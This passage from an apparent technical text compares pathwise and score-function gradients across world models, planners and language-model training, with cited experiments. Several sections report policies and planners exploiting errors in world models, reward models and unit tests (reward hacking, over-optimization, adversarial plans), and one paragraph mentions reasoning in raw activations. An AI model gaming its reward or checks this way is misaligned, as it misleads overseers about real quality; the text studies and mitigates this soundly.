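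The model's derivatives still have to be accurate. On a simulated three-link swimmer, Heess and colleagues shrank the model from 20 hidden units per state dimension to 5. SVG(∞) then performed much worse, while SVG(1) still learned the task. They note that errors in the model's gradient can compound during backpropagation, just as its prediction errors compound in a forward rollout.

### Long chains of derivatives

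Each step back through the world model multiplies the gradient by the derivative of the dynamics, so the gradient can explode, as it can in a long denoising chain. If each step multiplies it by 1.2, it grows about 9,100-fold over 50 steps. If each step multiplies it by 0.9, about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, and the early actions get almost no credit.

The factor by which each step multiplies the gradient usually varies, which makes the gradient noisy as well as large. Suppose each of 50 steps multiplies it by 1.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. A run with 25 of each multiplies the gradient by 3.4. The average over all runs is 117, because a few runs with many large factors raise it, and the standard deviation is about 2,600. Averaging 1,000 trajectories would still leave a standard error of about 83.

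In a chaotic system, small differences between states keep growing although the states stay within bounds. The return then has a limited range but very steep slopes, like the evaluator with a ripple. As a rough example, suppose the return is the sine of 9,100 times the first action, and that action has Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1. The earlier formulas give a pathwise variance of about 41 million and a score-function variance of about 50. The true gradient, averaged over the action noise, is practically zero, so the pathwise samples are almost entirely sampling error.

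Contact causes a related problem because the return can jump depending on whether a foot touches the ground or misses it. An exact simulator may have no useful gradient at the jump, while a neural network tends to smooth it into a short, steep slope. Few samples land on that slope, and those that do have very large gradients.

One remedy is to backpropagate through fewer steps and use a critic to estimate the value of what follows. Heess and colleagues tested this approach, in an algorithm called SVG(1), on bodies with discontinuous contacts, including a gripper, a two-legged walker and a one-legged body that had to stay upright after a fall. It solved every task. On an arm inside a walled box, a version that reused old data learned faster and reached higher final performance than the other algorithms tested. The experiment that came closest to isolating the gradient estimator used swimmers,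 which have no contacts. SVG(1) outperformed an actor-critic method that used a score-function gradient and the same code for learning the critic, though the difference was small on the three-link swimmer.

### From Dreamer to DreamerV3

The Dreamer agents generate states with the model instead of reusing recorded ones, so they depend on its predictions as well as its slopes. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which starts imagined trajectories from recorded states and runs each one for 15 steps. Like REPPO's, its target blends returns that switch to the critic's estimate after different numbers of steps, with about 49% of the weight on the full 15. For continuous actions, the actor follows the pathwise gradient through all 15 steps. If the slope grew by a factor of 1.2 per step, it would end up only about 15 times larger, and Dreamer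 also scales down gradients that are too large.

On 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input, Dreamer averaged a score of 823 after 5 million environment steps, while D4PG, an improved version of DDPG, averaged 786 after 100 million. Without the critic, Dreamer's actor optimized only the rewards within the imagined steps and failed on tasks where an action's reward comes later.

For discrete actions, Dreamer used *straight-through gradients*. The forward pass uses the action the actor sampled, and the backward pass computes derivatives as if the actor had output its action probabilities instead. The gradient has low variance but is biased, because the world model received the sampled action rather than the probabilities.

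DreamerV2, from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, made the latent states discrete as well, so every pathwise update now needed straight-through gradients. Its actor update was a weighted mix:

ρ · (score-function gradient) + (1 − ρ) · (pathwise gradient through the model)

Hafner and colleagues reasoned that the pathwise part might learn faster at first and the unbiased score-function part might reach a better solution, but after their experiments they used only one part in each domain. The score-function gradient worked substantially better on Atari games, which have discrete actions, and the pathwise gradient did on continuous control, so they set ρ to 1 for Atari and 0 for continuous control. DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level performance on the 55-game Atari benchmark by learning entirely inside a separately trained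 world model.

"Unbiased" here refers to the imagined return. If the world model is wrong, even an exact gradient of that return trains the actor on the wrong objective.

DreamerV3 uses the score-function gradient for both discrete and continuous actions. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues state this choice alongside the actor's loss in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), but give no reason for it. They wanted an agent that needs no retuning between domains, and a single estimator fits that aim. With one set of hyperparameters, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data.

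| Agent | Continuous actions | Discrete actions | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Pathwise | Pathwise, straight-through | Efficient use of the model's derivatives |
| DreamerV2 | Pathwise, straight-through for the states | Score-function | Bias and variance, and better results on each kind of task |
| DreamerV3 | Score-function | Score-function | None stated with the loss |

The reasons for DreamerV2's choices concern bias, variance and performance, not exploitation of the model. DreamerV3's actor no longer depends on the model's gradients, but it still learns from the model's predicted states and rewards, so it could exploit errors in them.

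### Errors in the predicted states

Suppose a world model wrongly predicts that a robot can walk through a wall. Correcting the critic would not help if it already values the far side correctly, because the error is in the predicted result of the action. Dreamer has some protection against such errors because it alternates 100 training updates with one episode in the real environment. If the actor walks into the wall during an episode, the model's training data soon includes the collision.

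Some recent systems train a world model once, on recorded data, and then use it for planning without training an actor. For each new problem, they search for a sequence of actions whose predicted final state is closest to the latent state of a goal image. This is more like an adversarial attack on a single image than like training an actor, because each plan only has to work for one input. A common safeguard is *replanning*, where the robot carries out part of the plan and then searches again from the state it has actually reached.

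### Smoothing the model with adversarial training

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) studied a planner that improves its actions by gradient descent through the world model. They measured how much further from the goal the actions ended in the simulator than the world model had predicted. On 50 maze problems, this gap grew as gradient descent continued. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which uses no gradients, showed practically no gap.

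They tried two ways of retraining DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen image encoder. *Online World Modeling* runs the gradient-based planner, carries out its plans in a simulator and trains the model on what really happened. This is close to how a robot's critic gets corrected. *Adversarial World Modeling* needs no simulator. It applies the fast gradient sign method to the latent state z and the action a, and minimizes

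E[max over small δ, δ′ of ‖f(z + δ, a + δ′) − z′‖²]

where z′ is the recorded next state. The target stays the same when the action changes, so the model in effect learns to react less to small changes in its input, whether or not the real environment would.

The table compares the planners when they use replanning, on 50 problems per task. The figures are success rates in percent, except for Rope and Granular, which are scored from 0 to 100 on how closely the final shape matches the goal.

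| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, simulator data | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a T-shaped block) | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze (steer a ball) | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall (go through a door) | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Rope | 18 | – | 39 | 39 |
| Granular (push particles) | 74 | – | 79 | 80 |

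Adversarial training helped on every task and brought the gradient-based planner up to or near CEM's level, in about a tenth of the planning time. Several of its leads over CEM are small. For example, 98% against 92% is a difference of three problems. Plots of the planning cost became smoother, with fewer local minima, and the gap between model and simulator shrank.

Simulator data helped only on PointMaze, and even there the gap didn't shrink. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the shape of the cost surface matters more than missing data, which is not necessarily the cause of the gap. This may not extend to actors that learn continuously, because the retraining was a single pass over a limited set of plans.

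### Planners that use no gradient

A search can exploit a world model without differentiating it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested CEM and *model predictive path integral control* (MPPI), which averages sampled plans with more weight on those that have a low predicted cost. Their CEM works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a Gaussian distribution.
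2. Predict the outcome of each one with the world model.
3. Keep the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and refit the Gaussian to them.
4. Repeat for 30 iterations and return the Gaussian's mean as the plan.

Tian and colleagues ran each iteration's plan in the simulator, always from the original state and without replanning. On the Wall task with DINO-WM, the predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost started to rise after iteration 11. The success rate peaked at 56% at that iteration, then fell to 39% after 30 iterations and 28% after 60. With another world model, LeWM, the success rate fell less, from 68% to 64% on Cube, where an arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

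A plan is called *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but the simulator shows that it doesn't. Of the problems that a planner solves in at least one iteration, the share that its final plan fails is its *adversarial rate*. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of 148 problems in at least one iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of those 122, a rate of 52%.

| Task | Planner | World model | Adversarial rate | Problems lost, out of those solved at some iteration |
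|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI | DINO-WM | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | CEM | DINO-WM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | MPPI | JEPA-WM | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | CEM | JEPA-WM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | CEM | LeWM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | MPPI | LeWM | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | CEM | LeWM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| TwoRoom | MPPI | LeWM | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| TwoRoom | CEM | LeWM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
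| PushT | CEM | LeWM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| PushT | CEM | JEPA-WM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | CEM | DINO-WM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rate overstates how much harm the longer search does, because plans also change between success and failure by chance as the search continues. On Wall, the best single iteration solved about 83 problems, roughly a third fewer than the 122 solved in at least one iteration. Tian and colleagues could compare a failing plan with an earlier successful one on 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems. The failing plan had the lower predicted cost every time, which chance fluctuation would not explain.

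The candidates' costs suggest how this happens. On Wall, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs at iteration 10, but only 44% did at iteration 20. As the search narrows, the remaining candidates probably differ less in real quality, so the model's errors increasingly determine which ones are kept.

Much of the damage on Wall came from a flaw in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned from both and predicted only about half the real change in position, so the search chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut CEM's adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised its success rate from 39% to 82%. The model's validation loss had looked normal before the correction. The flaw explains the highest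 adversarial rates better than a general weakness of world models would, but it does not explain the failures on Cube, where only 3% of actions left the range of the training data.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Scores computed from the model's predictions did not distinguish failing plans from successful ones. On Wall, the predicted cost had an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better, at 0.47. The failing plans had realistic predicted final states because the search had selected them for final states close to the goal.

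Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the actions between two consecutive predicted states. Their models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five actions lead to the same state, so the network recovers only the sum of the actions. The *round-trip check* adds a penalty to the planning cost when this sum differs from the sum of the planned actions. A plan that relies on a mistaken prediction is likely to fail this check, because real movements like the predicted one required different actions.

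On Wall, the check raised the success rate of CEM's final plans from 39% to 76% and cut its adversarial rate to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall gained the most, rising from 56% to 94%. Stopping CEM at its best iteration gave only 56% on Wall, and penalizing disagreement within an ensemble of models gave 61%. The check produced no significant gains for planners that already had a low adversarial rate. In that group, success with JEPA-WM on PushT fell from 67% to 52%, but this drop wasn't significant either.

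The penalty is itself a learned score, so a longer search may exploit its errors too. When Tian and colleagues doubled the search to 60 iterations, the success rate on the Wall task with the penalty fell from 76% to 65%.

The problem is much less visible with replanning. On Wall, CEM reached 88% success without the check and 89% with it, partly because the standard setup stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans get worse. On Cube, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

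### How much of this is the gradient's fault

CEM draws samples, keeps those with good scores and makes similar ones more likely, much as a score-function method does. It never uses the model's gradient, but its plans still exploited the model's errors and got worse as the search continued. Enough selection on a flawed prediction can therefore produce adversarial plans even without gradients.

A gradient may still make things worse in some cases. On PointMaze, Agrawal and colleagues found the growing gap for gradient descent and practically none for CEM. Tian and colleagues also measured an adversarial rate of 0% for CEM on that task. Following the gradient there seems to have led to errors that sampling missed. This doesn't mean CEM is robust in general, given its results on Wall. Tian and colleagues tested no gradient-based planner, so their adversarial rates cannot show which kind of search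 exploits a model more.

The size of the search space probably matters. A Wall plan has 50 numbers (25 actions with two coordinates each). By the earlier formula for a constant slope, 300 score-function samples would give a gradient estimate with a cosine of about 0.93 to the true slope, so sampling can detect nearly everything that differentiation can. For a 512-by-512 colour image, 1,000 samples gave a cosine of about 0.04. Agrawal and colleagues also planned human body movements, using 768 numbers per plan (16 actions with 48 numbers each). Sampling may miss more of a model's errors in a space that large, but CEM also found worse plans than gradient descent over the longest horizon, even with the original model.

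## Language models: why text is trained from samples and not from reward slopes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary) at a time. At each step the network computes a number for every token, called its *logit*. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. If a logit rises by a hundredth, the draw usually picks the same token as before and occasionally picks a different one, so the choice doesn't change smoothly with the logits. Backpropagation can carry a reward model's gradient back to the chosen token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, but not through the draw to the logits.

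Score-function methods avoid this obstacle because they never differentiate the reward model. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the log-probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log π(y|x) = Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The policy gradient multiplies every token's term by the same factor, the reward minus the baseline, so a useless sentence in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Working out which tokens contributed to the reward is an open research problem.

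### A three-word vocabulary

Suppose an actor has to name a T-shirt size. Its vocabulary is "small", "medium" and "large", which it picks with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The right answer, "medium", earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The average reward is therefore 0.1, which serves as the baseline.

If the actor draws "medium", the score-function update changes the three logits in proportion to

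0.9 × (−0.45, 0.90, −0.45) = (−0.41, 0.81, −0.41)

If it draws "large", the update is −0.1 × (−0.45, −0.10, 0.55), which makes "large" slightly less likely. Averaged over all draws, the update is (−0.045, 0.09, −0.045), which makes "medium" more likely.

Using the reward model's slope instead requires an embedding for each word. If the three words have the embeddings −1, 0 and 1, and the reward model computes 1 − e² from an embedding e, it scores them correctly as 0, 1 and 0.

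The first relaxation feeds the reward model the probability-weighted average of the embeddings. Here the average is 0.45 × (−1) + 0.10 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0, which is the embedding of "medium". The reward model gives it a perfect score with zero slope, so training stops, although the actor gives the right answer only 10% of the time.

The second relaxation is the straight-through gradient that Dreamer used. Here the reward model scores the drawn word, and the backward pass treats it as the mix. The change in each logit is then

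(its probability) × (its embedding − the mix) × (slope at the drawn word)

If the actor draws "large", the slope is −2 and the update is (0.9, 0, −0.9), which moves probability from "large" to "small". Drawing "small" does the reverse, and drawing "medium" changes nothing, so no draw raises the logit of "medium".

Both relaxations fail here because the reward model's score is nonlinear in e between the points that represent words. If the score were linear in e, both would match the average score-function update exactly.

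### Gumbel-softmax and its temperature

The pathwise gradient for a robot's torque first separated the random noise from the weights. A similar trick exists for words. Add an independent random number gᵢ to each logit ℓᵢ and pick the word with the largest total. If gᵢ = −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this picks every word with exactly its softmax probability. *Gumbel-softmax* replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth version, in which word i gets the share

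exp((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

A lower *temperature* τ brings the result closer to a single word. Suppose the noise for the three sizes is 0.2, 1.0 and 0.9, so that "large" has the highest total. Its share is 45% at τ = 2, 77% at τ = 0.5 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1.

A low temperature therefore gives the reward model something close to real text, but it makes the gradient erratic. At τ = 0.1, the derivative of the share of "large" with respect to its own logit is about 0.009 in this draw, but it would be 2.5 if two words were nearly tied. As τ falls, the gradient's bias shrinks and its variance grows, and at zero the derivative no longer exists (Nel, 2026, *GRADE*). Developers often pass the winning word forward and use the Gumbel-softmax shares in the backward pass.

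### Attempts to train through the reward model

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) for text ran into this obstacle early, because the generator learns from the discriminator's slope. In 2016, Kusner and Hernández-Lobato used Gumbel-softmax to let that slope reach a generator of discrete sequences. But the resulting soft outputs are mixtures of tokens, while real text consists of whole tokens, so a discriminator could identify generated text just by checking for mixtures, without learning anything about how good the writing is.

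Recent work has used reward slopes to train models on sequences other than ordinary text. Some speech synthesizers contain a language model that generates discrete speech tokens, which other networks turn into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) trains such a model with a recognizer that takes speech tokens as input. The reward is the log-probability that the recognizer assigns to the original text, and Gumbel-softmax lets its gradient reach the language model. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) uses the same method with a KL penalty. Speech is a favourable case because the developers built the evaluator around the actor's own tokens and the evaluator's score is smooth. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* backpropagates rewards through whole generation runs for DNA and proteins, whose alphabets have only 4 and 20 letters.

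Nel applied the idea to English by training Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a reward model built on the same network. After 250 updates, the straight-through version of his method averaged a test reward of 0.763, compared with 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO. The version that passed soft mixtures forward averaged 0.590, and its gradients sometimes exploded. The standard deviation of the gradients was 0.003 for the straight-through version and 0.050 for REINFORCE.

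The test reward came from the same reward model that trained the actors, and no person or second model judged the reviews. The straight-through actor also moved much further from the original model, to a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. A high score at a large divergence could mean better reviews or over-optimization against the reward model. Both runs made the same number of updates, but the straight-through run took about two hours and REINFORCE about one, so REINFORCE could have made roughly twice as many updates in the same time.

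*∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward slope while the model is answering, without changing the model's weights. The model drafts a full answer, and gradient steps adjust the draft's logits to raise the reward plus the log-likelihood of the text. The second term is meant to keep the draft close to text on which the reward model is reliable. The method then redraws only the next token from the adjusted logits. If the token changes, the model writes a new continuation, and the method keeps the change only if the reward model scores the new answer higher. Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 20% on a difficult mathematics benchmark, and results on a par with GRPO training.

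### When soft inputs mislead the reward model

A *diffusion language model* starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few tokens per step, in any order. At each step it computes a probability distribution for every blank, so a reward model's gradient can adjust the logits of all the remaining blanks before the model fills in any of them. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) studies how to compute that gradient.

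They describe two errors, and reducing one tends to increase the other. The *vocabulary error* is the distance from the reward model's input to the nearest real token embedding. Reward models train only on real tokens, so their scores become less reliable as this distance grows. The *approximation error* is the distance from the reward model's input to the soft mix through which the gradient flows. A soft mix has no approximation error but can have a large vocabulary error, while straight-through has no vocabulary error but can have a large approximation error. Both errors are largest when the model is unsure of a token, because the mix then lies far from any single token's embedding.

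Their method, EntRGi, blends the two inputs separately for each blank:

input = (1 − w) · soft mix + w · sampled token, with w = H / log K

where H is the entropy of the blank's distribution and K is the vocabulary size. For the T-shirt actor, w is 0.86, so the input is mostly the sampled word. If the actor gave "medium" a probability of 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, w would be 0.10 and the input would be mostly the mix, which by then is nearly a real word anyway.

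Distance to the nearest token doesn't always reveal a misleading mix. The mix of "small" and "large" landed exactly on "medium", so it had no vocabulary error, but it still misrepresented what the actor would write. Such a coincidence is much less likely with embeddings of realistic length.

Tejaswi and colleagues tested Dream, a diffusion language model with 7 billion parameters, on three sets of prompts. Each method generated four responses per prompt. The table gives the best reward among the four on one set, RewardBench-2, and the score from a separate judge model. The temperatures control how varied the model's samples are.

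| Method | Reward, temperature 0.1 | Judge, temperature 0.1 | Reward, temperature 0.7 | Judge, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gradient | 0.18 | 3.74 | 2.99 | 4.15 |
| Soft mix | 2.19 | 4.12 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Straight-through | 2.95 | 4.19 | 3.62 | 4.22 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 | 4.22 | 3.91 | 4.25 |

All three gradient methods beat plain sampling, by a wide margin at the low temperature, where four samples differ little from one another. At 0.7, the judge's scores are much closer together. Also at 0.7, EntRGi raised the reward on another set, RM-Bench, from 5.11 to 5.70, but the judge's score rose only from 4.02 to 4.04, which is within the noise. The gradient methods also use more computation per response.

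With up to three or four gradient steps per round of filling in blanks, the reward and the judge's score mostly rose together. Taking more than four steps led to over-optimization, and the judge's score collapsed, although on RewardBench-2 the reward kept rising until about the fifth step.

The researchers also used guided responses as training data in a method called RGRL, which generates responses with the help of the reward model's gradient and then trains the language model to make those responses more likely. The gradient affects the weights only through the generated text. After the same number of training steps, RGRL's reward was up to 0.90 (70%) higher than that of a version of GRPO for diffusion models. In wall-clock time, RGRL converged faster in only one of four settings. The reward scores again came from the reward model used in training.

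### Testing the reasons for staying with samples

PPO and GRPO remain the usual methods for training language models with rewards. The clearest reason is that many rewards come from program checks, such as unit tests, which provide no gradient. A developer could train a differentiable network to predict a check's result, but the actor could then exploit that network's errors.

Some experiments support the argument that mixed embeddings are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Nel's soft version did much worse than his straight-through version, and Tejaswi and colleagues also found that the soft version did worse at low temperature. But at their higher temperature, it scored better than straight-through on all three prompt sets. Mixed inputs seem to make the reward model less reliable without making its gradient useless.

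Mismatched tokens also make reward gradients less effective, but don't rule them out. Nel's method weights the reward model's embeddings by the actor's probabilities, so both networks must use the same tokens. Tejaswi and colleagues relaxed this requirement by giving any token missing from the reward model's vocabulary an embedding of zero, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. They tested LLaDA, another diffusion language model, with a reward model that shared only 45% of its vocabulary. EntRGi still raised the best reward on RewardBench-2 from 1.77 to 2.80. In training, the largest gain over GRPO was 0.52, smaller than with matching tokens.

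A score-function update treats the finished text as fixed, so the network can process all its tokens in parallel. A pathwise update also accounts for how each token affects every later one, which makes the backward pass a chain as long as the text. Nel kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each step and recomputed intermediate results to save memory, but his responses were at most 64 tokens long. Estimates of the compute and memory needed for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens are extrapolated from such small cases. Exploding gradients in 50-step image generators suggest that memory would not be the only difficulty.

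The forum post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* suggests letting a model reason in raw activation vectors instead of tokens, so that backpropagation can run through the whole chain of reasoning. The post and its comments offer arguments but no experiments. They acknowledge that gradients through long chains can vanish or explode, and one commenter points out that a policy gradient can optimize the same objective with ordinary tokens.

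The last reason is that pretraining makes the score-function method's noise tolerable. Nel recounts a 2024 study by Ahmadian and colleagues, who found that simple variants of REINFORCE match or beat PPO when tuning language models on human preferences. They argued that variance matters less than it did in older problems because a pretrained model starts from such a good position. The experiment shows that simple score-function methods work well, but their explanation has not been established. Nel's straight-through gradients are much steadier, which suggests that the score-function noise remains and that training can succeed despite it.

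### Over-optimization from samples alone

Learning from samples does not protect a language model from its reward model's errors. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, gold scores fell for models trained this way.

Reward models still have errors that a policy can exploit. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, compared a reward model with the human preferences in its own training data and discarded the roughly 25% of pairs on which they disagreed. Some of those human labels were probably mistakes, but if even some of the disagreements were the reward model's errors, a policy could exploit them. Lochab and Zhang added a small network that learns which scores are plausible for a given response and corrects the rest. They report that reinforcement learning with the corrected scores delayed reward hacking, which implies that it still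 occurred.

Program checks can also mislead a policy that learns from samples. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, point out that unit tests never cover everything, and that mathematical checks usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two formatting constraints each. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if both were met. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

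### Which reward errors matter to a sampling policy

Shang and colleagues explain this result with a theory of which responses gain probability during training. They consider an actor that chooses from a finite set of responses by softmax and follows the exact gradient of its expected reward. If the responses share no features, the logit of response y changes at the rate

π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where V is the current average reward. A response gains ground only if it scores above average, and its pull is proportional to how often the actor already produces it.

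Two kinds of error are therefore mostly harmless. If the evaluator misjudges a response but still scores it below the starting average, the response will generally not gain probability, which does harm only if it was actually among the best. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect at first, because the gradient weights each response by its probability π(y). The proof uses exact gradients, which include every response, so this effect doesn't depend on the actor rarely sampling them.

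The theorem guarantees that protection only for a limited training time, where time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Suppose the misjudged responses have a total starting probability of one in a million, the largest error is 2 points and each response's feature vector has length 1. The errors then shift the policy by at most 1% up to a time of about 0.92. If the responses share no features, no logit can move by more than about 1.8 in that time. By a time of 1.4 the theorem guarantees nothing, but this is a worst-case bound, so the real protection may last longer.

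Relaxed gradients add further errors. A score-function update depends only on the scores of real responses. A soft-mix update depends on the reward model's slope at mixtures that no response contains, and a straight-through update depends on its slope at real tokens. Correct scores do not guarantee correct slopes, so a reward model could score every possible text perfectly and still produce misleading gradients under both relaxations, as in the T-shirt example.

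Surprisingly, scoring a mediocre response too low can help training. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 0.2, and everything else earns −1. The average reward is −0.64. The mediocre response's logit then rises about 176 times as fast as the best one's, and the actor concentrates on it. Shang and colleagues prove that the actor can stay there for an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough at the start. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 removes this trap and lets probability move directly to the best response. Conversely, giving a bad but common response a middling score can trap the actor, even though the best response still scores highest.

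Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly makes training slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the actor is likely to produce. If the variance of those scores falls by a factor of 1,000, their lower bound on training time rises tenfold. The result applies to the exact gradient of the expected reward, so a less noisy estimate would not remove the limit.

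To test their theory on real models, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the gains with another reward model, whose scores they treated as the true ones. Ordinary ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of which reward model would produce the largest gain. A version that ignores mistakes on below-average responses usually predicted better, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not help consistently. At least for these models and prompts, errors on rare text therefore don't seem to be the main reason accuracy predicts the gains so poorly.

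## Making an evaluator's slope trustworthy

An evaluator's scores can be nearly right while its slope points the wrong way, as in the ripple example. An evaluator can also rank outputs wrongly across a wide range. If a reward model scores purple pictures above better ones, following its slope moves the policy toward purple pictures, even if the slope is perfectly smooth. A remedy that corrects the slope may leave the ranking unchanged, and some remedies correct neither and only slow the policy's optimization.

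### Fitting the critic's slope

In DDPG and TD3 the actor uses only the critic's slope, yet training fits only the critic's values. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, put a limit on the harm this can do. Let Q be the true value, Q̂ the critic's estimate and L an upper limit on the size of the actor's Jacobian. Then

‖true gradient − estimated gradient‖ ≤ L/(1 − γ) · E‖∂Q/∂a − ∂Q̂/∂a‖

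By the deterministic policy gradient theorem, both gradients are averages over the same states of the actor's Jacobian times an action gradient. Their difference is therefore the average of the Jacobian times the error in the slope, and replacing the Jacobian with its upper limit gives the bound. The factor 1/(1 − γ) also multiplies the true gradient, so a γ near 1 does not by itself increase the relative error.

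The bound does not include the critic's error in value. A critic that scored every action 50 points too high would still give the right update, but the ripple can reverse the update even though its error never exceeds 0.1.

No one observes the true slope, so D'Oro and Jaśkowski's algorithm, MAGE, builds a target for it from the temporal-difference error

δ = r(s,a) + γQ̂(s′,μ(s′)) − Q̂(s,a)

Differentiating δ with respect to the action and setting the result to zero gives the slope that the critic ought to have:

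∂Q̂/∂a = ∂r/∂a + γ(∂s′/∂a)ᵀ · ∂Q̂(s′,μ(s′))/∂s′

Suppose the reward is −a², each unit of action moves the next state by 0.5, and the next state's value rises by 4 per unit of state. With γ = 0.9, the target slope at a = 1 is −2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = −0.2. The 0.5 is ∂s′/∂a, which comes from a learned dynamics model because a real robot can't be differentiated through.

The critic then minimizes

‖∂δ/∂a‖ + λ|δ|

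The second term is the ordinary error in value. Without it, the slope of a critic trained on a pendulum task quickly became nearly zero for every action, even though D'Oro and Jaśkowski gave it the exact dynamics. They don't know why this happens. They set λ to 0.2 in their main experiments, and on HalfCheetah several other values of λ also gave better results than the same algorithm with an ordinary critic.

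To test the critics' action gradients directly, they froze a randomly initialized actor on the pendulum task and trained only its critic, again with exact dynamics. MAGE's critic came steadily closer to the true gradient, while the ordinary critic failed to predict it at all. Ordinary critics nevertheless train good policies, which D'Oro and Jaśkowski call surprising. Part of the explanation may be that they measured the total difference between the critic's gradient and the true one, which counts a gradient with the right direction but the wrong length as an error.

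MAGE learned at least as fast as every baseline on all the control tasks tested, over the first 100,000 steps and five runs per task. The gain at the end of training is less clear. On HalfCheetah, its best average return was 9,661, compared with 8,373 for the version with an ordinary critic, but the spreads were about 2,800 and 1,900 respectively. The published figure for plain TD3 is 9,637.

Training with MAGE takes about twice as long as with the ordinary critic. MAGE also needs the slope of the reward, although on a task called Pusher it did almost as well with a learned reward as with the true one. Using a much smaller dynamics model lowered its return. The dynamics model learns from recorded next states, not from their slopes, so MAGE partly moves the original problem from the critic to the dynamics model. MAGE has no counterpart for reward models that score pictures, because people's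 choices between finished pictures contain no slopes.

An older method avoids the dynamics model. Balduzzi and Ghifary (2015), in *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies*, add small Gaussian noise ε to the input of a function f and fit a straight line to the results:

minimize E[(f(a + ε) − w·ε − b)²]

As the noise shrinks, w approaches the slope of f. A separate network learns to output w for every state and action, so the method is similar to the two-point gradient in oCPG, except that it is learned. In one test, an actor had to output seven numbers taken from robot-arm records, and its only feedback was the distance between its output and the right answer. It did about as well as methods trained on the right answers.

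### Flattening the reward model

If reward hacking is an adversarial attack, as Kim and Sim hold, one answer would be to train a robust reward model. They consider this impractical because it would take a more expressive network and more human labels. Gradient penalties on discriminators and adversarial training of world models likewise change the evaluator's weights. Their method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), leaves the reward model alone and replaces each score by the lowest score nearby:

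r̃(x) = min over ‖δ‖ < ρ of r(x + δ)

A picture on a narrow peak then earns little, because a slightly different picture scores much lower. Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so RSA-FT takes one step of length ρ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. It treats the generator's weights the same way. One update goes as follows:

1. Generate a picture and move it a distance ρ against the slope of the reward.
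2. Move the generator's weights a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
3. Compute the gradient of the reward with both changes in place, treating the changes as constants.
4. Apply that gradient to the original weights.

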